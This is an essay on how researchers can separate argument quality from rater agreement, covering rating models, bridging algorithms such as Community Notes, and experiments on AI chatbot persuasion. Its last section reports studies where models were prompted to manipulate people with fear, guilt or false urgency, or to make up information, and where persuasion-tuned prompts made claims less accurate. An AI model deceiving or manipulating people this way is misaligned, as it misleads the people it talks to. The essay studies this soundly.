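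Even where people share the relevant values, "weak" can mean different things in different experiments, and an argument that researchers call weak may still be good enough to persuade people. Adding the three weak arguments to the strong one increased support for the cultural centre, but in a similar experiment about a railway line, adding three weak arguments reduced it. Obermaier and Koch noticed that participants had given the weak arguments for the cultural centre an average rating of 3.14, slightly above the middle of the scale, compared with 2.82 for the railway. In a later experiment on health checks, adding moderately strong arguments to a strong one increased support, while adding weak arguments reduced it.

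A researcher can rely less on shared values by keeping the consequence the same and varying only the evidence for it, as the Nijmegen experiment did. However, this tests only the factual part of an argument, and it still depends on participants caring about the consequence. Better statistics on deterrence would not persuade retributivists, for instance.

### Why exams are easier than abortion

The exam was a convenient topic because students mostly want the same things from a university. Few object to better teaching or higher starting salaries, and hardly any think that a friend's career is good evidence for a new graduation requirement. People in the pretest would therefore tend to react to the arguments much like people in the experiment. The students also started with roughly the same position, since Petty and colleagues had chosen a proposal that students would generally dislike.

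In Petty and Cacioppo's model, an argument is any information that helps a person judge an issue by whatever that person considers important. In their example of a cigarette advertisement, a list of facts about tar content might be a strong argument for smokers over fifty, while rugged outdoor scenery might be one for teenagers who smoke to impress their friends. They also acknowledge that researchers can choose topics for which good arguments are available, or make up the facts if necessary.

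On abortion, people disagree about what is important. The argument that "a ban would force women to continue pregnancies against their will" will draw mostly favourable thoughts from people who support abortion rights. Many opponents will think instead of the fetus, and their thoughts will be mostly unfavourable, even if they consider the argument just as carefully and accept its factual premise. If the pretest readers mostly support abortion rights, the researcher will call the argument strong.

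This also undermines the defence that the labels are a tool for detecting whether people are thinking carefully. A student who thinks carefully about the exam will usually like the arguments labelled strong, but a careful opponent of abortion may reject the arguments for abortion that carry the same label. If people respond almost the same way to strong and weak arguments, they could be thinking carefully but have different values, or they could be not thinking at all.

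Making a topic more personally relevant may not make people think about it more objectively. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective thinking from biased thinking, in which people mainly produce thoughts that favour one side. They expect objective thinking from a couple comparing mortgages, who don't mind which bank turns out to be best, and more bias from parents who have to decide whether their own children are delinquents. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, proposes that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only when people have few existing ideas about the topic, and its experiments gave this some support. Most adults already have plenty of ideas about abortion, so a personal stake may not lead them to think about it without bias.

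### When one side chooses the strong arguments

This invented example shows what can happen when the pretest readers lean one way and the participants don't. A researcher writes four arguments for abolishing the death penalty and asks a panel of liberals to list their thoughts about each. The table shows the percentage of their thoughts that are favourable, and what that percentage would have been for conservatives.

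| Argument for abolition | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Courts have sentenced innocent people to death. | 80% | 60% |
| Executions violate human dignity. | 85% | 25% |
| A death sentence costs taxpayers more than life imprisonment. | 40% | 65% |
| A famous actor opposes executions. | 20% | 10% |

Going by the liberal panel, the arguments about innocent people and human dignity count as "strong" and the other two as "weak". The researcher then tests the arguments on liberals and conservatives who all think about them carefully. On average, 82.5% of the liberals' thoughts about the strong arguments are favourable, compared with 30% for the weak ones, a gap of 52.5 points. Among the conservatives, the averages are 42.5% and 37.5%, a gap of 5 points.

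If attitudes follow these thoughts, the researcher will find that strong arguments persuade liberals much more than weak ones do, but that argument strength makes little difference to conservatives. This result depends on who chose the strong arguments. A conservative panel would have chosen the ones about innocent people and cost, and the gap would then have been 45 points for conservatives and 7.5 for liberals. The researcher could easily conclude from the first result that conservatives pay less attention to reasons, and from the second that liberals do, even though the people and the four arguments are the same.

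The problem is worse when a study includes arguments on both sides. People tend to accept weaker arguments for conclusions they like, so a liberal panel may rate a mediocre argument against the death penalty as strong and an equally mediocre argument for it as weak. The "strong" group would then contain mostly liberal arguments, and the study would partly measure how persuasive liberal conclusions are.

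Researchers can reduce this risk by creating the difference in quality themselves and using a panel only to check it, as Deans-Browne and Singmann did in their experiments on everyday political arguments. Most of the people who confirmed the difference were Democrats, but the researchers hadn't used their reactions to create it.

### Can people predict which messages will persuade?

Many pretests skip the list of thoughts and ask people how persuasive a message is. This saves time, and some evidence supports it. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error.

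*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), an essay by O'Keefe, argues that such correlations can't show whether the message people rate higher is really the more persuasive one. Suppose three people see message A and three similar people see message B, with these invented results:

| | Rated persuasiveness | Attitude afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3, 5, 7 (average 5) | 2, 4, 6 (average 4) |
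| Message B | 4, 6, 8 (average 6) | 1, 3, 5 (average 3) |

Across all six people, rated persuasiveness and attitude correlate at 0.83, because people who like a message also tend to like what it recommends. Some of them probably agreed with the recommendation before they read the message. But message A leaves people with more favourable attitudes even though message B has the higher average rating, so a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the wrong message.

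In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed studies that had measured both the rated and the actual persuasiveness of pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more persuasive only a little more than half the time, and he concluded that pretests based on such ratings are hardly more informative than tossing a coin.

Professionals don't seem to do much better. In 2024 David Broockman and colleagues compared predictions by political practitioners, such as campaign workers, with the effects that political messages had in large survey experiments. Both the practitioners and members of the public did barely better than chance.

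One reason may be that messages often differ little in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to emphasise gains or losses, and found small average differences in persuasiveness. When two competent messages have nearly the same effect, even a good judge will often pick the wrong one. People might do better with messages as different as the Duke statistics and the story about the author's friend.

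These results don't show that people are bad at judging argument quality. Someone who gives the story about the friend a low score for cogency hasn't made a mistake if the story persuades people, because the score wasn't a prediction of how persuasive it would be. For the same reason, a researcher can't confirm that quality ratings are accurate by showing that the higher-rated arguments change more minds.

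They do count against substituting one kind of rating for the other. For example, scores for "effectiveness" in the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues depend on the kind of judgment that O'Keefe and Broockman found unreliable. Selecting strong arguments by asking "How convincing is this?" creates a further problem, because some people will judge the reasoning and others will guess how an audience would react.

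## Which methods can separate quality from agreement?

When people rate an argument, the score partly reflects their own politics. Researchers have several ways to remove that influence, but all of them depend on assumptions that no one can confirm from the ratings. A simple model shows what those assumptions are.

### A model of a rating

Suppose that every rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = argument quality + rater severity + agreement effect + error

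Quality is a property of the argument and is the same for every rater. Severity is a property of the rater and is negative for someone who gives everything low marks. The agreement effect is positive if the rater accepts the conclusion and negative if they reject it. Error covers everything else, such as lapses of attention.

Researchers observe only the rating, which combines the argument's quality, the rater's severity and error. Errors average out over many raters if they are independent. Researchers can estimate how much raters differ in severity if the raters score some of the same arguments, or if arguments are assigned to raters at random. They can't estimate the absolute level of severity, because the ratings would be the same if every argument were one point better and every rater one point harsher.

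To estimate the agreement effect, researchers need raters from both sides. If every rater supports the death penalty, high scores for the arguments in its favour could come from quality or from agreement. The model also assumes that an argument has the same quality for everyone. If supporters and opponents rate an argument differently because they hold different values, the model counts that as an agreement effect, even when the difference is legitimate.

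For example, an argument for the death penalty and an argument against it might both have a quality of 5. If the raters are equally severe, and agreement adds 1 point while disagreement subtracts 1, supporters give the argument for the death penalty 6 and the argument against it 4, and opponents do the reverse. With eight supporters and two opponents, the argument in favour averages (8 × 6 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 5.6.

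| Panel | Size of the agreement effect | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight supporters, two opponents | 1 for everyone | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Five supporters, five opponents | 1 for everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Five supporters, five opponents | 1.5 for supporters, 0.5 for opponents | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Balancing the panel gives the right answer only if agreement affects both sides' ratings equally. If the arguments for and against the death penalty both have a quality of 5, and agreement shifts supporters' ratings by 1.5 points and opponents' by 0.5, then supporters rate the two arguments 6.5 and 3.5, and opponents rate them 4.5 and 5.5. The researcher would see the same four ratings if the argument for the death penalty were better, with a quality of 5.5 against 4.5, and agreement shifted both sides' ratings by 1 point.

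Let D be the true difference in quality, S the supporters' agreement effect and O the opponents'. The gap between the supporters' two scores is D + 2S = 3, and the gap between the opponents' is D − 2O = −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that S + O = 2, but with three unknowns and only two equations, D could still be 0, 1 or many other values. Recruiting more raters makes the four averages more precise but still doesn't determine D.

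Unequal effects are a realistic worry, since Republicans showed a much larger one than Democrats in the American experiment on health care.

### Adjusting for the rater's stance

The simplest remedy is to ask raters for their views and correct for them. A researcher with eight supporters and two opponents can count each opponent four times, which brings both averages in the example back to 5. Or they can fit a regression and report the score it predicts for a neutral rater. The scoring of the Argument Evaluation Test separates people's judgment from their opinions in a similar way.

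Giving the two sides equal total weight corrects for a lopsided panel but reduces precision. With weights of 1 for the eight supporters and 4 for the two opponents, the panel is only as precise as (8 × 1 + 2 × 4)² / (8 × 1² + 2 × 4²) = 6.4 equally weighted raters. The weighting still assumes that agreement affects both sides' ratings by the same amount.

The researcher also has to ask raters for their views before they read the arguments, because a very good argument may convert some opponents. If these raters report their new view afterwards, the regression attributes part of their high ratings to prior agreement and underestimates the argument's quality.

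Raters' political knowledge can matter as well as their stance. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked people in the Netherlands and the United States to label the positions expressed in political sentences. Those who knew more about politics were more likely to find a position in a sentence that didn't explicitly state one. Two raters with the same view of the death penalty might likewise read an argument differently because one of them can fill in what it leaves out.

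Researchers usually can't adjust old ratings for the raters' views because nobody recorded those views. Balanced panels are also rare. Romberg and colleagues found only five datasets for which researchers had selected raters to balance some characteristic, such as ideology or gender.

### Mirror-image arguments

Human raters can also score mirror-image pairs like those suggested for testing AI models. For example, one argument might cite a study finding that murders fell after a state abolished the death penalty, and the other might cite an equally careful study finding that they rose.

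If the two arguments in such a pair are equally good, D is 0. This supplies the missing equation, so the researcher can calculate both agreement effects. A gap of 3 points among supporters means S is 1.5, and a gap of 1 point among opponents means O is 0.5.

The researcher can then correct the same people's ratings of ordinary arguments. Suppose supporters of the death penalty give an ordinary argument for it 7.5 and one against it 3.5, while opponents give both 5.5. The researcher lowers each group's score for its own side and raises its score for the other side, by 1.5 points for supporters and 0.5 for opponents. Both groups' corrected scores are 6 for the argument in favor and 5 for the one against, a gap of 1 point. Averaging the uncorrected scores of a balanced panel would give a gap of 2 points.

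The result depends on the researcher's judgment that the mirrored arguments were equally good. A rater who reasonably marks one down because its finding contradicts earlier research would look biased.

Many real arguments also have no mirror image. For example, the closest counterpart to the argument that courts have sentenced innocent people to death is that prisons have released murderers who killed again, which relies on different facts and raises different moral questions. An agreement effect measured on arguments about statistics may also differ in size from the effect on arguments about human dignity.

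### Damaging one step

A researcher can avoid comparing opposite conclusions by using minimal pairs, which are two versions of one argument that differ in a single step. For example:

> Murders fell by 10% in the states that introduced the death penalty and stayed level in neighbouring states. So the death penalty deters murder.

> Murders fell by 10% in the states that introduced the death penalty and by 10% in neighbouring states. So the death penalty deters murder.

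The comparison with neighbouring states supports the conclusion in the original argument and undermines it in the damaged version. Half the supporters and half the opponents read each version. Because the conclusion is the same, agreeing or disagreeing with it raises or lowers a group's scores for both versions by the same amount, and subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. If supporters' scores drop from 6 to 4 and opponents' from 4 to 2, both groups have responded equally to the damage, even though they disagree about how good the argument is.

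Comparing ratings of an original argument and a flawed version works less well near the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, opponents who give the original a 2 can lower their rating by only one point, so they will seem less sensitive to the flaw than supporters who drop from 6 to 4. Signal detection theory deals with some problems of this kind but adds its own assumptions.

Minimal pairs also show only whether raters notice a particular flaw, not whether the arguments for the death penalty are better than those against it. The flaw has to matter to the rater, too. Retributivists, for instance, may give both versions the same low score. In the Nijmegen experiment on oral exams, which used this design, students hardly ever mentioned the flaws.

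### Granting the premises

People often reject a political argument because they reject its value premise. A researcher can set that disagreement aside by spelling out the premises, asking raters to suppose they are all true, and asking how well they support the conclusion. An opponent of the death penalty can then say that the deterrence argument for it would be strong if the state should do whatever prevents the most murders.

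These conditional ratings leave out acceptability, so even the argument for rationing food would do very well. It is therefore better to ask separately how acceptable the premises are. With invented numbers, the results for the deterrence argument might look like this:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable is the value premise? (0 to 10) | 8 | 2 |
| If the premises are true, how well do they support the conclusion? (0 to 10) | 7 | 6 |

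The answers to the two questions show that nearly all the disagreement is about the value premise, whereas a single overall score would show only that supporters rate the argument higher.

The scores depend on how much the researcher writes into the premises. If the value premise is strong enough to make the argument logically valid, everyone should give it the highest score for support, so the scores no longer distinguish between arguments. People also find it hard to follow the instruction, as the syllogism studies showed.

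### Ratings from an argument's own side

Researchers can also have only supporters of the death penalty rate the arguments for it, and only opponents rate the arguments against it. All the raters then accept the conclusion, and most will share the values behind it. Their ratings can show which arguments each side considers its best, which is useful to anyone who wants to avoid testing a weak version of a view.

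The scores are weak evidence of which side's arguments are better. In the example with unequal effects, supporters would rate their own argument 6.5 and opponents would rate theirs 5.5, although both have a quality of 5. People also accept weaker arguments for conclusions they like, so a side's favourite argument may contain an error that an opponent would easily spot. A researcher can reduce this risk by asking opponents to list specific flaws and asking the argument's own side whether each objection is fair.

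### How bridging works

Stance adjustment requires researchers to know the raters' views. Bridging algorithms infer those views from the ratings, then look for items liked by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections or context to misleading posts. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta initially built its own version on X's algorithm, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

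Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm when the company was still called Twitter. It codes "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

This closely resembles the model of a rating given earlier. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is, and the note intercept estimates the note's quality. The product of the rater's factor and the note's factor replaces the agreement effect. It raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

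The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, and people who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together on the line. No one specifies in advance what the line represents. In the United States, it mostly separates left from right. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the line, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

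The algorithm also penalizes large numbers, five times as heavily for intercepts (0.15) as for factors (0.03). It therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before crediting a note with quality. The table applies these penalties to three invented notes. For simplicity, it sets the overall mean at 0.5, assumes all raters are equally generous, and fixes the rater factors at 1 for the left and −1 for the right.

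| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight left-wing raters say "helpful"; no right-wing raters take part | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Eight left-wing raters say "helpful"; two right-wing raters say "not helpful" | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Eight left-wing and two right-wing raters all say "helpful" | 100% | 0.49 | 0.01 |

In the original version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown publicly, so only the note that both sides found helpful would qualify. The note with 80% support gets no credit for quality because the raters' politics fully explain its ratings. When only left-wing raters take part, their approval could reflect either the note's quality or their politics, and the unequal penalties attribute five-sixths of it to politics, whereas equal penalties would have split it evenly.

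Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with a simpler rule that selected notes rated helpful by at least 84% of raters. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, notes chosen by bridging did better than the alternatives by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. People who saw these notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the simpler rule, the reduction was 22%. But the researchers had used this survey to choose their algorithm, which tends to inflate the winner's results. In a later survey of 15,935 users, the reduction for notes chosen by bridging was 26%.

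Researchers who already know which group each rater belongs to can use a simpler score. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes two from online discussion platforms. Remesh takes the lowest approval rate in any group, and Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates together. These scores can rank the same two comments in opposite orders. Suppose that 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and that 60 of them approve of each comment. The first comment has the approval of 60% of each group, so Remesh gives it 0.6 and Polis gives it 0.36. The second has the approval of 30 people in the larger group and all 30 in the smaller one, so both platforms give it about 0.43.

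### Does bridging reward what offends nobody?

Critics worry that the easiest way to please both sides is to avoid substance. Ovadya and Thorburn support the approach but acknowledge in *Bridging Systems* (2023) that it could encourage shallow content such as cat memes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) raises a similar concern that systems using language models might promote generic content with broad appeal but little substance.

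Bridging identifies arguments that both sides rate highly, but whether it rewards platitudes depends on the question raters are asked. If they are asked whether they like the statement "the death penalty is a serious matter, and both sides deserve a hearing", everyone might give it 6 out of 10. It would then rank above an argument that supporters rate 7 and opponents rate 4. If they are asked how well the reasons support the conclusion, both sides should give the statement a very low score because it contains no reasons, so bridging would not favor it.

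The evidence from Community Notes partly supports the critics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same periods:

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, frauds and impersonation were published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that factual notes can go unpublished because they are divisive. Publication rates alone can't show how often this happens, since people may also write worse notes during elections. The algorithm seems to select for more than inoffensiveness. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers were published, well above average.

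In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues analyzed data on 70 million links shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging raised the quality of the sources at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics. They suggest taking the topic into account. A researcher studying arguments can do this by comparing arguments only within a topic, so that arguments about abortion aren't ranked against arguments about school timetables.

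A more serious problem is that both sides can approve of the same mistake. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that some people on the left and right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Supporters and opponents of a policy may both fall for the sunk cost fallacy. Bridging can't detect errors like these because it removes only the approval that divides raters.

Raters may also disagree along more than one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second dimension improved its predictions of ratings it hadn't used. The paper interprets this dimension as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least over institutions and 11.7% of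 those that divided them most. The notes that divided raters most also had low intercepts in the two-dimensional model, so some may have been less helpful. Even so, a panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the death penalty could be lopsided in its trust of government crime statistics.

Bridging works only if raters report what they really think. In September 2022, Community Notes began basing the right to write notes on how often a person's ratings matched the eventual verdict on each note. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues reconstructed the raters' positions before and after the change. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their political alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

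Alimohammadi and colleagues infer that people had started to rate strategically. The company also changed owners that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause. As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose scores are predictable from their own past behaviour, even if they usually disagree with the majority. Researchers who pay crowd workers a bonus for matching other people's answers risk creating the same incentive to conform.

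### Shared exam scripts

Examiners use "bridging" in a related sense, to mean connecting graders who mark different students. Suppose two graders each mark half of a large class, and one gives an average of 62 while the other gives 70. The first grader could be stricter or have weaker students. If both graders also mark the same few scripts, and the first gives those scripts 8 points less on average, the difference is due to strictness. The university can then add 8 points to the first grader's other marks.

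A fuller version of the method also corrects for graders who spread their marks more widely than others:

mark = grader's shift + (grader's stretch × student's ability) + error

The shift measures how generous the grader is, and the stretch measures how many extra marks the grader gives for better work. The method assumes that graders broadly agree about what good work looks like. Researchers who divide thousands of arguments among raters can use it in the same way, by having every rater also score the same small set of arguments.

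The shared set has to include arguments from both sides. Suppose it contains only arguments in favour of the death penalty. In the original example, supporters give these 6 and opponents give them 4, so the opponents seem 2 points stricter. Adding 2 points to all the opponents' ratings would raise their score for an argument against the death penalty from 6 to 8, when its quality is 5. The 2-point gap came from political disagreement rather than strictness, so correcting for it would make the bias worse.

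### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person in a written conversation. In Caplan's version, someone writes a defence of a view they reject, and people who hold the view try to tell it from defences written by their own side. The writer passes if the judges can't reliably do so.

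This measures how well the writer understands the other side, or at least how well they can imitate it. It doesn't measure the quality of the argument. A writer could pass by repeating a popular but bad argument for the death penalty, and fail with an excellent one that supporters had never heard.

The test can still help researchers design a study. A liberal researcher who writes arguments for both sides may give conservatives weaker ones without meaning to. If conservative judges can pick these out from arguments that conservatives wrote, the researcher should replace them. Passing the test makes it less likely that the arguments are caricatures, but it doesn't show that the two sides' arguments are equally strong.

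### When one side has better arguments

Several of these methods achieve fairness by treating the two sides symmetrically. Balanced panels assume that agreement affects ratings equally on both sides, and mirror-image pairs assume that the two arguments in each pair are equally good. Some researchers might go further and rescale the scores so that arguments for and against a policy have the same average. This removes any advantage due to the raters' politics, but also any advantage one side has because its arguments are better.

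Rescaling ratings so that both sides of a debate have the same average removes any overall difference between the sides. If a researcher did this to ratings of the arguments Americans made for and against slavery in the 1850s, they would conclude that the two sides argued equally well. The ratings could still show which arguments were the best on each side.

Bridging doesn't avoid this problem. In the earlier panel, supporters scored the two arguments 6.5 and 3.5, and opponents scored them 4.5 and 5.5. The Community Notes formula fits these scores perfectly if both arguments have a quality of 5 and the rater factors are 1.5 for supporters and −0.5 for opponents. It fits them just as well if the qualities are 5.5 and 4.5 and the rater factors are 1 and −1. Which answer the algorithm gives depends on the penalties its designers chose. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly argue that X's choice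 of penalties affects how much polarising content never gets a public note.

Unequal results don't prove bias either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.9% of annotated posts by right-leaning Americans had a public note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning Americans. The algorithm could be favouring one side, right-leaning users could be posting more misleading claims, or left-leaning users could be deleting more of their posts after a note appears.

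Researchers need evidence from outside the ratings to choose between such explanations. They can check whether an argument's factual premises are true, whether its sources exist and whether it ignores an obvious alternative explanation. If the arguments on one side fail these checks more often, that is a reason to accept the difference in scores. These checks help much less when the arguments differ mainly in their value premises, such as whether a murderer can deserve to die.

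## What can studies of AI persuasion conclude about argument quality?

Many experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's political opinions, but few of them measured whether the chatbots' arguments were good. Most researchers measured something easier, such as how many factual claims a chatbot made or how often it tried to frighten people. They didn't need to find impartial raters for this, but it limits what their results can show about argument quality.

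### Counting and checking claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. When they told it only to be as persuasive as possible, it moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points compared with a control group. When they told it to focus on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.60 points. Some prompts based on psychological research did worse than the basic one, including one that used "moral reframing", which means connecting the policy with the person's own values.

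The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from what the models had said. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims tended to change opinions more.

The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared to 78% with the other prompts. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies. Among open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the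 share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

False claims do not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of making so many claims.

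The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the arguments got worse either. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. If we round these to 25 and 10, the average conversation contained about 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones with the information prompt, and about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones without it. Whether the longer case was better or worse depends on which claims were false and how much the conclusion relied on them.

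### What a fact-check leaves out

Suppose a chatbot argues against the death penalty by saying that most countries have abolished it, that death penalty trials cost more than other murder trials, and that courts have sentenced innocent people to death. Suppose also that a fact-checker gives all three claims full marks. This settles whether the factual premises are true, but a reader still has to answer several other questions before deciding whether the argument is good:

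- **Relevance:** is the fact that other countries have abolished the death penalty a reason for this one to do so?
- **Weight:** does the risk of executing an innocent person outweigh whatever good the death penalty does?
- **Value premises:** may the state ever kill a prisoner as a punishment?

Accuracy scores also weight all claims equally. If one of five claims in a conversation is false, the conversation scores 80%, whether the false claim is a wrong date or an invented study that the whole argument depends on. And an argument that relies entirely on human dignity may contain no checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded conversations without any claims from their accuracy figures for individual models, so those figures don't cover such arguments.

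The number of claims is no better as a measure of quality. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and made the AI write at human length and speed.

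So the AI was more persuasive because it could say more. The extra reasons may have persuaded people because they were good, or because there were so many of them. The debate experiment can't separate these explanations because the AI's longer replies contained both more good reasons and more reasons overall.

Information may also affect people's stated attitudes more than their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Providing information seemed to drive the changes in attitude but not those in behaviour.

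### Counting manipulative cues

In Google DeepMind's study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues looked for bad methods of persuasion. In experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, and how often people changed their beliefs or took some action afterwards. They define rational persuasion by whether the evidence withstands scrutiny, but their experiments didn't measure that.

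One version of the model had instructions to use these cues. A second version had the same goal, but with an instruction not to deceive anyone in place of the instructions to manipulate. Other participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more beliefs than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On investments and health supplements, the first version did better on some measures but not others.

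Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict success. This finding doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds did so for good reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary version of an AI model moves people 5 points with reasons and 1 point with manipulation. The manipulative version devotes less of each reply to reasons, so it moves people 3 points with reasons and 3 with manipulation. Both versions move people 6 points in total, but manipulation accounts for a sixth of the ordinary version's effect and half of the manipulative version's.

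The study also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

A conversation with none of the eight cues can still mislead. A chatbot that mentions only the studies favouring its side isn't using fear, guilt or false urgency, but its evidence might not hold up once the omitted studies are considered. All the models and cards in the experiment had a side to argue for, so this kind of selection was part of the design.

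Researchers can test whether arguments withstand scrutiny by making people scrutinise them more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants learned that a campaign chatbot was meant to persuade them. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, and the chatbot's effect on their opinions was 6.83 points smaller. Part of its usual effect must therefore depend on something besides the arguments. But this doesn't show that the arguments were bad, since people can reasonably trust a claim less when its source has a motive to mislead.

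### Asking people how strong the arguments were

A few studies did ask participants to rate the arguments. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked Americans to describe a political issue they cared deeply about, and GPT-3 wrote arguments for and against each person's position during the survey. In one experiment, participants rated eight of these arguments for strength on a seven-point scale and for factual accuracy on a four-point scale.

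| | Core issue | Less important issue |
|---|---|---|
| How much stronger people rated arguments for their own side (seven-point scale) | 2.69 | 0.46 |
| How much more accurate people rated arguments for their own side (four-point scale) | 1.22 | 0.18 |

The gap in strength ratings was nearly six times as large on the issues people cared about most. People's judgments of factual accuracy followed the same pattern, although an argument's accuracy shouldn't depend on which side it supports.

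Participants may have rated arguments for their own side higher because GPT-3 wrote better arguments for that side. To check how good its arguments were, Velez and Liu had 200 other people compare some of them with arguments from Kialo, a debating website. These raters preferred GPT-3's arguments in 50% of comparisons when the arguments opposed the original participant's position, but in only 40% when they supported it. Relative to Kialo, GPT-3 did worse on the side that participants rated higher. But the raters never compared arguments for opposite sides with each other, so this doesn't rule out a difference in quality.

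Velez and Liu didn't use the ratings to label arguments strong or weak. Doing so would have built the agreement effect into the labels. According to *The Fairest Test*, an essay by one of the researchers, the project also found that mild arguments against people's core positions made them less certain, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme.

How convincing people find a chatbot is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot designed to shift moral judgments succeeded, yet the 53 participants didn't find it significantly more convincing than a control chatbot. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small difference.

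*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a larger experiment, found a similar mismatch. Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they judged, such as how accurate and compelling it was, but the models had much the same effect on people's opinions.

Researchers could instead have another AI model rate the arguments in the transcripts. But Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) that AI judges overrate arguments that fit their own beliefs.

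### Changing the arguments on purpose

Experiments are more informative when researchers control the content of the arguments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep quality the same while varying how GPT-4 presented its arguments about immigration and schools. Some people read a general message, others read one tailored to them, and others had a conversation. Attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points in most conditions, with no clear benefit from tailoring or conversation.

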